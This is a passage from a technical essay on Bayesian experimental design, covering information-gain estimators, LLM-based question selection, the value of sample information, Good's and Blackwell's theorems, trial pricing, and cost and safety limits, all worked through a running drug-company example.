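3. Draw M fresh values from the prior and average the probability of y over them. This estimates how probable y was overall.
4. Take the logarithm of the first probability divided by the second.
5. Repeat all this N times and average.

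In symbols,

EIG ≈ (1/N) Σₙ log₂ [ p(yₙ | θₙ) / ( (1/M) Σₘ p(yₙ | θ′ₘ) ) ]

The estimate is too high on average, however large N is, because it subtracts the logarithm of a noisy average, which tends to fall below the logarithm of the true value. For the assay, whose true EIG is 0.119 bits, the estimate averages 0.24 bits with one inner sample, 0.18 with two and 0.13 with ten. For the knockout, it averages 1.9 bits with one inner sample, though there is only 1 bit to learn about H. With ten inner samples, the estimate is still 0.07 bits too high for the knockout, compared with 0.01 for the assay. Because the bias differs between candidates, it could reverse the order of two with close scores.

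The method is also slow, because each of the N outer samples needs M inner ones. Rainforth and colleagues report that its typical error shrinks at best with the cube root of the total computation, compared with the square root for ordinary sampling. Making the error ten times smaller therefore takes about 1,000 times as much computation, while ordinary sampling would need 100 times as much.

Rainforth and colleagues explain a method that Goda and colleagues found in 2022 for removing the bias. It starts with a rough estimate and adds a series of corrections, each using twice as many inner samples as the last. The series is infinite, so the program picks one correction at random and divides it by the probability of picking it. The estimate is right on average, and its error shrinks at the usual square-root rate, though a single estimate can take a lot of computation.

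Variational methods, which fit an approximation once and reuse it, avoid the inner loop altogether. If q(y) approximates how often each result occurs, then

EIG ≤ average of [ log₂ p(y | θ) − log₂ q(y) ]

and if q(θ | y) approximates the posterior, then

EIG ≥ average of [ log₂ q(θ | y) − log₂ p(θ) ]

Both bounds become exact when the approximation does. Suppose a program estimates that the assay comes out positive 60% of the time, when the true rate is 50%. The upper bound is then 0.148 bits. If the program also estimates the probability of H as 0.6 after a positive result and 0.4 after a negative one, the lower bound is 0.088 bits. The true value, 0.119 bits, lies between them. These bounds may be good enough for ranking experiments, since a rival experiment whose lower bound is above 0.148 bits must be more informative.

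A laboratory can also use the lower bound to search over thousands of temperatures or doses. A program can adjust the design and the approximation together to raise the bound, and the true EIG will be at least that high. Raising an upper bound would be risky, because the search could settle on a design where the approximation is bad. The lower bound works even with simulators that can produce results but can't calculate how probable each one was.

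### Policies trained in advance

All these methods do their calculations during the experiment, after each result. Deep Adaptive Design, introduced in 2021, does this work beforehand. It trains a neural network on many simulated experiments to choose designs that gain as much total information as possible over all the steps of an experiment. During the real experiment, the network uses the results so far to choose the next design almost at once.

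Rainforth and colleagues report that it also chose better than step-by-step methods did. They say this is because the network learns to allow for later experiments and avoids the errors that build up when a program approximates the posterior after every result. But the simulator has to be good, because the network is trained only on its output. Foster's thesis lists a wrong model and very long experiments among the method's limits.

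### Language models as the source of the forecasts

BED-LLM, from August 2025, uses a language model to forecast outcomes. In each round, the model proposes hypotheses, and the program discards any that conflict with the answers so far and gives the rest equal probability. The model then suggests several questions and estimates the probability of each answer under each hypothesis. The program uses these estimates to calculate each question's EIG and asks the question with the highest.

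Choudhury and colleagues tested BED-LLM on 20 Questions, in which the player has up to 20 yes-or-no questions to identify a hidden thing. The things to identify were 100 animals, 100 celebrities and 100 objects, and a second language model answered the questions. Across their setups, BED-LLM raised the success rate by an average of 37.4 percentage points over simply prompting the model to ask a good question. The table shows success rates for GPT-4o, with and without parts of the method. Each figure is uncertain by roughly 3 to 5 points.

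| Method (GPT-4o) | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt for a good question | 45% | 45% | 34% |
| Prompt for reasoning, then a question | 62% | 63% | 49% |
| Let the model judge which question is most informative | 70% | 50% | 42% |
| Rank by outcome entropy, without subtracting noise | 88% | 64% | 49% |
| Calculate EIG, but keep hypotheses that conflict with past answers | 25% | 52% | 19% |
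| BED-LLM in full | 93% | 86% | 64% |

Subtracting the noise helped in all 18 combinations of model and topic, by an average of 13 points. For GPT-4o, checking the hypotheses against past answers mattered even more. Without that step, the EIG calculation did worse than plain prompting on two of the three topics. The raw model grew too confident too early and kept proposing hypotheses that earlier answers had excluded, so the EIG was calculated from beliefs that contradicted the evidence.

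The method depends heavily on the possibilities the model can generate. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, still found only 26% of the objects. The tests also used 2024 models and covered only a guessing game and a task of learning people's taste in films. Neither task involves the difficulties of laboratory work, such as costly experiments and results that nobody can interpret.

### Training the skill into the model

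BED-LLM is slow because it queries the model many times for every question. Two papers from 2026 instead use EIG as a reward during training, so the model learns to ask informative questions directly.

In *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs*, Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of the model Qwen2.5 on 20 Questions. The 7-billion-parameter version more than doubled its success rate on topics it hadn't trained on. The 14-billion-parameter version improved by only 4.2 points on animals and 1.8 on plants. Both ran 25 to 36 times faster than BED-LLM, but beat it in only two of four comparisons.

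It isn't clear how much of the gain came from EIG. The reward also included a bonus for naming the answer, and the first stage of training used only that bonus because the untrained model rarely guessed. The trained 7-billion-parameter model guessed much earlier in the game. Hartmann and colleagues leave separating the two effects to future work.

They then tried the models on MediQ, a test in which a model questions a simulated patient before answering a medical question. Accuracy barely rose, from 46.7% to 47.6% for the smaller model and from 54.1% to 54.2% for the larger. The smaller model became less likely to commit to a wrong answer, while the larger became slightly more likely to.

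Kriz, Berthon and colleagues (2026), in *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs*, took the forecasts from a stronger model, GPT-5, which estimated how likely each answer was for each animal in a fixed list of 200. Hartmann and colleagues had used the model in training to generate the hypotheses and judge the answers, so its blind spots also affected its reward. Kriz and colleagues also trained the reasoning before the question, in addition to the question itself.

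Their model, a small version of Gemma 4, was trained only on animals but solved more games than the untrained version on animals, plants, celebrities and countries. The untrained model solved fewer games when it was allowed to reason before asking questions. The trained model took 39 seconds per game, compared with 2,376 seconds for BED-LLM.

For MediQ, they trained a separate version on guessing games about diseases. It raised accuracy from 90.5% to 94.7% on 95 skin cases, which is four more correct answers, and from 84.8% to 90.2% on 92 cases from other specialties, which is five more. The probability placed on the right answer also rose, which makes a real improvement more likely, but the test is too small to establish how large it is.

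The most instructive result came when Kriz and colleagues trained one version of the model on a list containing only mammals and then asked it to find any animal. "Is it a mammal?" has an EIG of zero on that list, so training did not favor one of the best opening questions. This version did worse than the untrained model on animals that weren't mammals, and even on mammals it did worse than a version trained on a mixed list. Missing hypotheses also do harm when the list is used for training, and that harm lasts until someone retrains the model.

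The papers disagree about how well BED-LLM works. Kriz and colleagues found that it improved only modestly on their base model with reasoning, and did worse than the base model without reasoning on some topics. In Hartmann and colleagues' tests, it scored below the untrained 14-billion-parameter model on animals. But Choudhury and colleagues saw an 8-billion-parameter model rise from 8% to 63% on animals with the same method, so poor forecasting by small models may not explain the weaker results. Hartmann and colleagues used a reimplementation, and details such as how strictly the program filters hypotheses could account for much of the gap. The published gains may not carry over to a laboratory's own model.

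### Which method suits which problem

Exact calculation is the obvious choice for a list of candidates like the company's. It takes a fraction of a second and adds no error of its own, so any spare effort is better spent improving the forecasts. The D-optimality formula is nearly as quick, even with thousands of unknowns, if the system is close to linear and the noise is close to Gaussian.

Nested Monte Carlo works well when the measurement is continuous, the number of candidates is modest, and the model can compute the probability of any result. It is easy to program and to check. Its slowness matters little if the experiment takes a week and the computer can run overnight. When two candidates score closely, the program should use more inner samples and check whether their order holds. Variational bounds are worth the extra complexity when there are too many possible settings to score one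 by one, or when the simulator can't compute probabilities.

A policy trained in advance makes sense when decisions have to come within seconds and the same kind of experiment will run many times, as in an adaptive survey or on a fast automated instrument. Speed matters much less at an ordinary bench. BED-LLM takes 2,376 seconds a game, or about two minutes a question over 20 questions, which is a negligible delay when choosing an experiment like an $8,000 knockout. This slower method also keeps its hypotheses in a list that a scientist can read and edit. A scientist who thinks of a new explanation can add it and get new scores the same day, whereas a trained policy may need retraining to take it properly into account.

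## Estimating what the result would be worth

An experiment has practical value only if at least one of its possible results would lead someone to act differently. If the company in the running example would launch its programme regardless of the result, the experiment cannot improve the launch decision, however much the company learns from it. Expected information gain (EIG) does not account for this because its formula includes no actions or payoffs.

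### Value for a decision

Write *a* for an action, θ for the truth, y for the result of an experiment, and U(a, θ) for the payoff. With no experiment, the company can only choose the action with the highest expected payoff:

value now = maxₐ E[U(a, θ)]

If it could learn the truth first, it would choose the best action for each θ. The average improvement is the expected value of perfect information (EVPI):

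EVPI = E[ maxₐ U(a, θ) ] − maxₐ E[U(a, θ)]

A real experiment provides a result instead of the truth, so the company would choose the best action for each posterior. The average improvement is then the expected value of sample information (EVSI):

EVSI = E_y[ maxₐ E[U(a, θ) | y] ] − maxₐ E[U(a, θ)]

As before, launching gains $60,000 if H is true and loses $40,000 if it is false, which averages a gain of $10,000 if the probability of H is 0.5. A company that knew the truth would launch only if H were true and would average 0.5 × $60,000 = $30,000. The EVPI is the difference, $20,000, and no experiment on H can be worth more than that to this decision. The company could therefore turn down a $25,000 study of H without forecasting its results.

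Launching breaks even when the probability of H is 0.4. A positive result from the quick assay (A) would raise the probability to 0.70, where launching would earn $30,000 on average. A negative result would lower it to 0.30, where launching would lose $10,000 on average, so the company would not launch and would earn nothing. The two results are equally likely, so the company would average $15,000 with the assay, $5,000 more than it expects now. With the knockout (B), the same calculation gives an average of $27,500.

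| Candidate | EIG about H | EIG about H and the transporter | Expected value with the result | EVSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, quick assay | 0.119 bits | 0.119 bits | $15,000 | $5,000 |
| B, knockout | 0.714 bits | 0.714 bits | $27,500 | $17,500 |
| C, instrument reading | 0 | 0 | $10,000 | $0 |
| D, transporter test | 0 | 1 bit | $10,000 | $0 |

D ranks first by total information but joint last by EVSI. Counting only information about H gives the same order as EVSI here, but the gaps differ, as the knockout provides six times as much information about H as the assay and is worth three and a half times as much.

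### More information, less value

Ranking experiments by their EIG about the relevant hypothesis can still put them in the wrong order. Suppose the company could also stain the cells. The stain turns them blue 30% of the time if H is true and never if H is false. Its EIG about H is 0.169 bits, more than the assay's 0.119. But the company would launch after either result, because blue would make H certain and clear would lower the probability of H only to 0.41. The stain is therefore worth nothing, while the assay is worth $5,000.

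The stain doesn't help because it can only confirm H, and the company was already going to launch. The company needs a test that could lead it to cancel the launch. The check on whether the gene is active, from the earlier table, has an EIG of only 0.108 bits, but it has a 10% chance of ruling H out. That would save the company $40,000, so the check is worth $4,000.

Uncertainty about H is greatest at a probability of 0.5, but EVPI is greatest at the break-even point of 0.4, where it reaches $24,000. At a probability of 0.9, the assay still provides 0.04 bits but is worth nothing, because even a negative result would leave the probability of H at 0.79, above the break-even point.

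### Good's theorem

None of the candidates has a negative EVSI, because free evidence never lowers the expected value of a decision, as the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, explains that Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence if one based on less is also correct, given that evidence. Frank Ramsey had already proved a version of Good's result in an unpublished note, and the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson had published a similar argument in 1931.

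The proof is short. For each action and each result, multiply the probability of the result by the expected payoff of the action given that result. For the assay this gives:

| | Positive | Negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | $15,000 | −$5,000 | $10,000 |
| Don't launch | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Best action for each result | $15,000 | $0 | $15,000 |

Without the assay, the company must choose one row and take its total. With the assay, it can choose the best entry in each column. Choosing column by column can't do worse, because the company could always choose the same row every time. If f(j, k) is the entry for action j and result k, then

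Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k)

The two sides are equal only if some single action is best for every result.

The theorem holds on average, so free evidence can still mislead. There is a 15% chance that H is true and the assay comes out negative, in which case the company would give up $60,000. There is a 35% chance that H is false and the assay comes out negative, which would save the company $40,000. The expected saving is $14,000 and the expected loss is $9,000, and the difference is the $5,000 found above.

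### What the theorem assumes

Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, spells out the proof's assumptions, one of which is that the experiment doesn't change the situation. He recalls an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to check, so it is already spent when he needs it. A biopsy that uses up the only tissue sample has the same problem.

Another assumption is that the decision maker is certain to update by Bayes' theorem and then choose the action with the highest expected utility. Neth, in *Rational Aversion to Information*, argues that nobody should be certain of this, and that someone who isn't may be right to refuse free evidence. The running example shows how. Suppose there is a chance q that the company will read the assay backwards, launching after a negative result and staying out after a positive one. A backwards reading is worth −$5,000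 on average, so the free assay is worth having only if

(1 − q) × $15,000 − q × $5,000 > $10,000

which requires q to be below 25%. This seems to me the exception most likely to matter in a laboratory that uses AI.

The language models that Choudhury and colleagues tested kept proposing hypotheses that earlier answers had ruled out. A system that updates its beliefs this badly can lose money by acting on new data, even when the data is free.

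### Risk and imprecision

Other exceptions come from decision makers who don't maximize expected utility at all. Many people prefer a certain $1,000 to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1,000, a 10% chance of $2,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 10% chance of $2,000 to an 11% chance of $1,000. No way of assigning utilities to the money makes both choices maximize expected utility. The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory allows them by giving extra weight to bad outcomes. Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019), in *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence*, set out the formula. For payoffs u₁ to uₙ, from worst to best,

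value = u₁ + r(P(at least u₂)) × (u₂ − u₁) + r(P(at least u₃)) × (u₃ − u₂) + …

If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. A cautious agent might have r(p) = p², which shrinks the weight on every improvement over the worst case.

A company this cautious would not launch today, because launching would be worth −$40,000 + 0.5² × $100,000 = −$15,000. After a positive assay, launching would be worth −$40,000 + 0.7² × $100,000 = $9,000, so it would go ahead. But consider how the plan of running the assay and launching on a positive looks today. It has a 15% chance of losing $40,000, a 50% chance of no gain or loss, and a 35% chance of gaining $60,000:

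−$40,000 + 0.85² × $40,000 + 0.35² × $60,000 = −$3,750

Doing nothing is worth zero, so the company would refuse the assay even if it were free. It would still accept the knockout, because the knockout is reliable enough to make the same plan worth about $11,600.

Some philosophers and economists take this refusal as a reason to reject theories like Buchak's. Neth thinks the argument is weaker than it looks, since people who maximize expected utility can also be right to refuse evidence if they doubt that they will update on it correctly. Ye, in *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making*, argues that the company can stay cautious without free evidence making it worse off, provided it commits in advance to whichever plan looks best today and is certain to stick to it. Here the best plan with the assay is to stay out whatever the result, so the assay neither harms nor helps the company. Philosophers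 disagree about whether it is rational to follow an old plan that one no longer prefers. A laboratory can avoid the dispute by writing its decision rule into the protocol before the experiment.

Imprecise probabilities cause a different problem. In *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, Bradley and Steele (2016) imagine ten black and ten white marbles divided in some unknown way between two urns, with ten marbles in each. A fair coin toss decides which urn a marble is drawn from. A bet on black wins 3 or loses 1. The chance of black is exactly 0.5, so the bet is worth 1. The bettor has no idea what is in either urn, so if she learned which one was chosen, her probability of black would spread to cover everything from 0 to 1, and the bet would be worth anything from −1 to 3. If her rule is to choose the option with the best worst case, she would then decline the bet and get nothing. Foreseeing this,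 she would pay almost 1 to avoid finding out.

Bradley and Steele prefer a more permissive rule, which rejects an option only if another is better under every probability in the set. Under that rule, she is allowed to avoid the evidence but never has to. Using a single probability removes the problem, but it may be falsely precise when nobody knows how the marbles are divided.

Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld, whom Neth quotes, concluded in 2008 that Bayesian decision theory with a single proper, countably additive prior was the only theory they knew of that never allows paying to avoid free data. A prior is proper if its probabilities add up to one, and countably additive if they still add up correctly over an infinite list of possibilities. Statisticians sometimes use improper priors to represent ignorance, and a program that uses them can't rely on Good's theorem.

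### Comparing experiments for every decision at once

Good's theorem compares an experiment with no experiment. In 1951 the statistician David Blackwell worked out when one experiment is at least as good as another for every possible decision, whatever the prior and the payoffs. The condition is that someone could reproduce the weaker experiment by adding noise to the results of the stronger one. In symbols, there must be probabilities g(z | y), which don't depend on the truth, such that

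P(z | θ) = Σ_y g(z | y) × P(y | θ)

where y is a result of the stronger experiment and z a result of the weaker. Ye gives the example of two weather forecasts, one right 90% of the time and the other 80%. Reversing the better forecast one time in eight gives 0.9 × 7/8 + 0.1 × 1/8 = 0.8, which matches the worse one.

The easy half of the theorem is that having the better forecast can't leave anyone worse off, because they could add the noise and then act as they would have with the worse forecast. The harder half is that if no such noise exists, the supposedly weaker experiment is strictly better for at least one decision.

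The knockout beats the assay in this sense, so, costs aside, the company can prefer it whatever decision the result will inform. A larger random sample also beats a smaller one. The stain and the assay can't be ranked this way, because neither is a noisy version of the other. For the present launch, the assay is worth $5,000 and the stain nothing. But suppose launching would gain $40,000 if H were true and lose $160,000 if it were false. The company would then launch only if the probability of H were above 0.8. No assay result could raise it that high, so the assay would be worth nothing. The stain has a 15% chance of making H certain, so it would be worth 0.15 × $40,000 = $6,000.

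For most pairs of experiments, as for the stain and the assay, no measure of information can rank the two correctly for every decision, so someone has to specify the decision.

### Pricing a clinical trial

Health economists calculate EVSI for real trials, and *Prioritisation and design of clinical trials* (Heath, Hunink and colleagues, 2021) describes the steps. Analysts first express health in money by putting a price on a quality-adjusted life year (QALY), a year of life weighted by how healthy it is. If a treatment provides 12 QALYs at a cost of $200,000, and society will pay $50,000 for each QALY, its net benefit is 12 × $50,000 − $200,000 = $400,000. The analysts then calculate EVPI and stop if it is low. Otherwise, they work out which unknown quantities account for most of it, since a trial should measure those. Finally, they calculate the EVSI of particular designs.

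The EVSI for one patient is usually small, but a trial informs the treatment of everyone who comes later. The analysts therefore multiply:

population EVSI = EVSI per person × people affected per year × years

*Assessing the value for money, from a policy maker perspective* (Breeze, Pidd and colleagues, 2025) estimates whether a full trial of SWiM would be worth its cost to England's health service. SWiM is an online programme that helps people keep weight off after a weight-loss course, and it costs about £221 a person. In a small earlier study, participants were 3.86 kg lighter than the control group after six months, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 7.83 kg lighter to 0.11 kg heavier.

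Four experts gave probabilities for the effect after one and two years. The team used a computer model to turn 3,000 draws from the uncertain inputs into lifetime costs and QALYs, valuing each QALY at £20,000. They then simulated 3,000 results for each of 24 trial designs, which combined six groups of patients, two lengths and two sizes. They estimated how much each design would improve the decision and counted the benefits over ten years.

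The cheapest design, with 500 people followed for a year, would cost £1,543,500. Dividing that by the number of people affected over ten years shows how much the result would have to be worth per person.

| People who recently finished | Number per year | Value per person needed to cover the cheapest trial | Designs worth more than they cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the five programmes | 89,742 | £1.72 | All four |
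| Diabetes prevention | 53,000 | £2.91 | All four |
| Behavioural weight management | 18,323 | £8.42 | All four |
| Digital weight management | 14,000 | £11.03 | None |
| Specialist weight management | 5,446 | £28.34 | None |
| Diabetes remission | 960 | £160.78 | None |

The three largest groups passed and the three smallest failed. The best design, which was also the most expensive at £2,568,667, would follow 2,000 people from all the programmes for two years. It would need to be worth only about £2.86 per person.

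These results depend heavily on assumptions. Counting benefits over five years instead of ten would double the value needed per person. The model also assumes that the effect fades to nothing by the eighth year, and the calculation assumes that the health service will act on the result. But the method makes each assumption explicit, so others can dispute it. The same multiplication applies to laboratories. If five equally valuable programmes depended on H, the knockout would be worth five times as much as it would be for one, and a system that counted only one programme would rank it too low.

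### Searching for the best design

Laboratories often want to find the best catalyst, alloy or temperature rather than test a hypothesis. Yu, Tutunov and colleagues (2026) say in *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization* that a typical materials problem has 5 to 15 adjustable variables, and that each trial can take days or weeks. Bayesian optimization handles such problems with a surrogate model, often a Gaussian process, that predicts the outcome at every setting, and an acquisition function that scores how useful it would be to try each setting next.

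A common acquisition function is expected improvement. If the best yield so far is f*, and the model forecasts a yield with mean μ and standard deviation σ at a new setting, then

EI = E[max(yield − f*, 0)] = (μ − f*) × Φ(z) + σ × φ(z), where z = (μ − f*) / σ

Here φ is the standard bell curve and Φ is the area under it to the left of z. In the earlier Gaussian process example, a precise run at 30°C gave a yield of 70. The forecast was 68 ± 4.4 at 32°C and 52 ± 10 at 60°C. Expected improvement is 0.92 points at 32°C and 0.14 at 60°C, so the next run should be at 32°C, even though the forecast there is below the current best. The yield at 60°C is much more uncertain, but it would have to beat its forecast by more than 18 points to improve on the current best.

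Expected improvement is a special case of EVSI in which the decision is which setting to adopt. It assumes that measurements are exact and that the laboratory will adopt only a setting it has tried. The knowledge gradient drops both assumptions:

KG(x) = E[highest forecast mean after a run at x] − highest forecast mean now

Suppose 30°C and 32°C are the only options, and a run at 32°C has measurement noise as large as the uncertainty in the forecast, 4.4 points. The knowledge gradient is then 0.48 points, about half the expected improvement, because a noisy result would change the forecast less than an exact one. The knowledge gradient can also be positive for a run whose own setting will never be the best. A small pilot reactor may never match the yield of the main one, so its expected improvement is about zero, but its results could still help show which temperature to use in the main reactor.

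Expected improvement is quick to calculate and a good default when measurements are precise. The knowledge gradient is worth the extra computation when measurements are noisy or when cheap trials inform expensive ones. Both are measured in points of yield, so someone has to decide what a point is worth before comparing either one with a cost.

### Research with no known use

EVSI can be calculated only for a specific decision, and much basic research doesn't inform one yet. Valuing such research at zero would be a mistake, since later decisions may well depend on it, but nobody can list those decisions with any confidence.

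One approach is to use a proxy for importance, such as the number of people with a disease or the number of other open questions that depend on the answer. Proxies are easy to calculate and draw on what researchers already know about which problems matter. Heath and colleagues accept that proxies can identify important areas, but point out that they don't establish whether more research is justified or how to design it. A proxy scores the topic, so a useless experiment on cancer gets the same score as a good one. Popular topics also tend to score well even when there is little left to learn.

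Another approach is to imagine particular uses and calculate EVSI for each. Suppose the company might one day develop a drug that blocks the transporter in candidate D. Working on the wrong transporter would waste $100,000, and a guess would be wrong half the time, so in that scenario the test is worth $50,000. A 10% chance of the scenario adds $5,000 to the test's value, and a 2% chance adds $1,000. The test costs $2,000, so the company only needs to judge whether the chance is above 4%, which is easier than estimating it exactly.

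Writing scenarios makes people state their reasons, but it leaves out uses that nobody has imagined. An enthusiastic scientist or a fluent language model can also always think of more scenarios. Scenarios tend to exaggerate the value of running an experiment now, too. The company could wait and run the transporter test if the drug project ever starts, so running it today is worth only the delay it would save. Scenario values are more convincing for experiments that nobody could run later, such as observing a rare event or sampling a melting glacier.

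The remaining approach is to use information as a stand-in for value. EIG is the EVSI of one particular decision. Suppose a forecaster must give a probability to each hypothesis, and her score is the base-2 logarithm of the probability she gave to the true one. She does best by reporting what she believes, her expected score is then minus the entropy of her beliefs, and an experiment raises that expected score by exactly its EIG. A laboratory that ranks experiments by EIG is therefore acting as if its job were to forecast the target well. That reasonably describes much of basic science, and the ranking requires no guesses about how the results will be used.

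Under expected information gain (EIG), a bit about one question counts as much as a bit about any other. Campbell-Moore and Salow remark that some truths seem to matter more than others, which is why people investigate ambitious theories instead of counting blades of grass. A program that chose its own questions by EIG could gain many bits by counting grass. Campbell-Moore and Salow also think that many comparisons of how much truths matter have no definite answer.

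These approaches work better together. Scientists can choose the questions and give them rough weights, using proxies and scenarios as evidence, and a program can then rank experiments on each question by EIG. If halving or doubling the weights changes the top choice, the program should show the scientists both rankings and let them decide. If one experiment is a noisy version of another, weights aren't needed to compare them, because Blackwell's theorem shows that the noisy version is never more useful.

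## Setting benefit against cost, planning ahead and stopping

The expected value of sample information (EVSI) is the most the company should pay for an experiment. To decide whether to run it, the company also needs to know the experiment's full cost, which is usually more than the bill for materials.

### What belongs in the cost

Besides money, King would count the time an experiment takes, the equipment it occupies, the scarce samples or reagents it uses up, its chance of failing, and any risk to safety or the environment. Staff time should be counted too, including the time of any scientist who has to give an opinion.

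We can put most of these costs into dollars by asking what else the laboratory could do with the same resource. An hour on a busy microscope costs whatever the next job in the queue would have been worth, while an hour on an idle one costs almost nothing. A tissue sample that cost $50 to collect may be worth thousands of dollars if it is the last one and another project needs it.

Time alone can change how experiments rank. Suppose each week of waiting costs the company $2,000, and the quick assay (A) takes one week while the knockout (B) takes four. The full costs are then $3,000 for the assay and $16,000 for the knockout. The assay's EVSI is $5,000 and the knockout's is $17,500, so the company would gain a net $2,000 from the assay but only $1,500 from the knockout.

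Failure also raises the cost. If an attempt works with probability p, and the technician can tell when it has failed and try again, the average number of attempts is 1/p. A knockout that costs $8,000 per attempt and works 80% of the time therefore costs $8,000 / 0.8 = $10,000 on average. A failure that nobody notices is worse because it gets mistaken for a result, so its probability belongs in the outcome forecast rather than in the cost.

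The best guide to an experiment's cost is what similar runs cost in the past. These figures tend to be lopsided, since a run seldom costs a third of the usual amount but a contaminated culture can easily triple it. Xie, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-aware Stopping for Bayesian Optimization*, deal with uncertain costs by fitting a bell curve to the logarithm of the cost. If that curve has mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

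average cost = exp(μ + σ²/2)

For a test with a median cost of $2,000 and a σ of 0.5, about two-thirds of runs would cost between $1,200 and $3,300, and the average would be about $2,270. The average is the right figure to subtract from the benefit. A program that used the median instead would underestimate the cost by 12%.

The range shows whether a better estimate is worth having. If the assay costs $1,000, the knockout has the higher net value as long as it costs less than $13,500. If past knockouts cost between $6,000 and $11,000, the company can choose the knockout without a better estimate.

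### Harms that should bar an experiment

If a formula subtracts a penalty for risk from the expected benefit, a large enough benefit can outweigh any harm. That is reasonable when the harm is a cracked flask, but not when it is the release of a pathogen, which nobody can reverse and which would hurt people who never agreed to the risk.

Pricing a rare disaster is also impractical, because its probability is hard to estimate. Suppose the knockout carried a 1 in 10,000 chance of an accident costing $50 million. The expected harm would be $5,000, and the knockout would still have a net value of $4,500. If the true chance were 1 in 1,000, the expected harm would be $50,000 and the net value would be −$40,500. A laboratory would need records of thousands of similar runs to tell those two probabilities apart, so it would have to rank the knockout using a guess.

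The alternative is to remove such experiments from the list before ranking the rest. *Constrained Bayesian Experimental Design via Online Planning* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows how to build limits like this into a planner. At each step, the program can choose only from an admissible set, however informative a design outside it would be. The program checks every step of a plan, which matters because a series of individually harmless steps can lead to a dangerous result, for example by bringing together two chemicals that react violently. King's proposed architecture for an AI Scientist separates the safety and permissions governor from the component that designs experiments.

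A laboratory that bars dangerous experiments still has to estimate risk. Almost anything done in a laboratory has a tiny chance of causing a serious accident, so a laboratory that barred every risk could do almost nothing. It has to set a limit and judge whether each new experiment falls within it. Safe optimization methods, which Guo and colleagues discuss, use past results to learn which settings stay within the limit, and allow only those that are very probably safe. One advantage of a limit over weighing risk against benefit is that a safety committee can set it without knowing how valuable an experiment might be, so an inflated estimate of the benefit can't justify an exception.

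### Subtracting cost or dividing by it

Peirce's ratio and Raiffa and Schlaifer's net value disagree about which of the company's four candidates is best.

| Candidate | EVSI | Cost | EVSI per dollar | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, quick assay | $5,000 | $1,000 | 5.00 | $4,000 |
| B, knockout | $17,500 | $8,000 | 2.19 | $9,500 |
| C, instrument reading | $0 | $500 | 0 | −$500 |
| D, transporter test | $0 | $2,000 | 0 | −$2,000 |

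The assay earns more per dollar, but only on $1,000, and the company cannot invest another $7,000 at the same rate. If it can afford either experiment, it should choose the one that gains $9,500 over the assay, which gains $4,000.

Running the cheap assay first and then deciding about the knockout doesn't help here. Assuming the two tests' errors are independent, the knockout's EVSI would be $9,300 after a positive assay and $15,700 after a negative one. Both figures exceed the knockout's $8,000 cost, so the company would run it either way. It would then launch only if the knockout was positive, whatever the assay had shown. The two experiments together are therefore worth $17,500, the same as the knockout alone, but they cost $9,000. The net value is $8,500, which is $1,000 less than for the knockout alone.

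The ratio is the right rule when the budget is fixed and there are many small, separate experiments to spend it on. If the company had eight programmes like this one, each relying on a different gene, and $8,000 for experiments, it could buy one knockout worth $17,500 or eight assays, one for each programme, worth $40,000 in total. If all eight assays tested the same gene, they would be worth only about $14,400, less than the knockout, because the later ones would largely repeat what the earlier ones found.

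Each experiment's cost also needs to be small compared with the budget. With one programme and $8,500, software that followed the ratio would choose the assay and leave too little money for the knockout. A standard fix is to compare the list the ratio produces with the single most valuable experiment the laboratory can afford, and choose whichever is worth more.

Subtraction can also handle a budget if the company charges more than a dollar for each dollar spent:

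score = EVSI − λ × cost

When λ is 1, money is freely available and the knockout scores higher. When λ is 3, a dollar could earn $3 elsewhere, so the assay scores $2,000 and the knockout −$6,500. The assay scores higher once λ exceeds about 1.8.

*The Lagrangian Structure of Cost-Penalized Active Feature Acquisition* (Bingham, 2026) analyses this score with expected information gain (EIG) in place of EVSI and shows that λ acts as the Lagrange multiplier for a limit on average spending. In 4,000 small problems with exact solutions, picking one test at a time by this score lost almost nothing compared with the best plan at the same λ. Bingham could not compute the best plan for a hospital dataset of 202,971 admissions, so the loss there is unknown. The cost penalty also led many methods to order no tests, so it helps to check a few values of λ before trusting the ranking.

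### Looking ahead

So far the company has chosen greedily, picking the best single next experiment. Look-ahead means also planning for the experiments that may follow it.

Suppose the knockout cost $12,000 instead of $8,000. Its net value would be $5,500, still more than the assay's $4,000, so a greedy program would choose it. But running the assay first could now save the company from paying for a knockout. After a positive assay, the knockout would be worth $9,300, which is less than its price, so the company would skip it and launch. After a negative assay, the knockout would be worth $15,700, so the company would run it. This plan has a net value of $5,850, more than either experiment alone.

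Look-ahead matters even more for experiments that only prepare for later ones. A calibration run reveals nothing about the gene, so its own EVSI is zero and a greedy program would never choose it. But scientists may be unable to interpret a later measurement without it.

King gives the full calculation for a scientist who wants to find the true hypothesis as cheaply as possible. Here H stands for all the hypotheses and their probabilities, not just the company's hypothesis:

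V(H) = min over e of [ c(e) + Σₒ P(o | e, H) × V(Hₑ,ₒ) ]

- V(H) is the lowest expected cost of finishing the job from the current state of knowledge.
- c(e) is the direct cost of experiment e.
- P(o | e, H) is the probability that the experiment will have outcome o, given current beliefs.
- Hₑ,ₒ is the updated set of beliefs after that outcome, so V(Hₑ,ₒ) is the expected cost of finishing from there.

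V is zero once the remaining hypotheses no longer need distinguishing. The formula is a recurrence because V appears on both sides, and a program solves it by working backward from the end.

For example, suppose exactly one of four equally likely genes causes the resistance, and an error-free test of any single gene costs $100. With two genes left, one test identifies the gene, so V is $100. With three left, the first test finds the gene a third of the time and otherwise leaves two, so V is 100 + (2/3) × 100, or about $167. With all four, V is 100 + (3/4) × 167, or about $225. Suppose another test can show which of two pairs contains the gene. If it costs $110, starting with it makes the total $210. If it costs $150, the total would be $250, so testing the genes one at a time is better.

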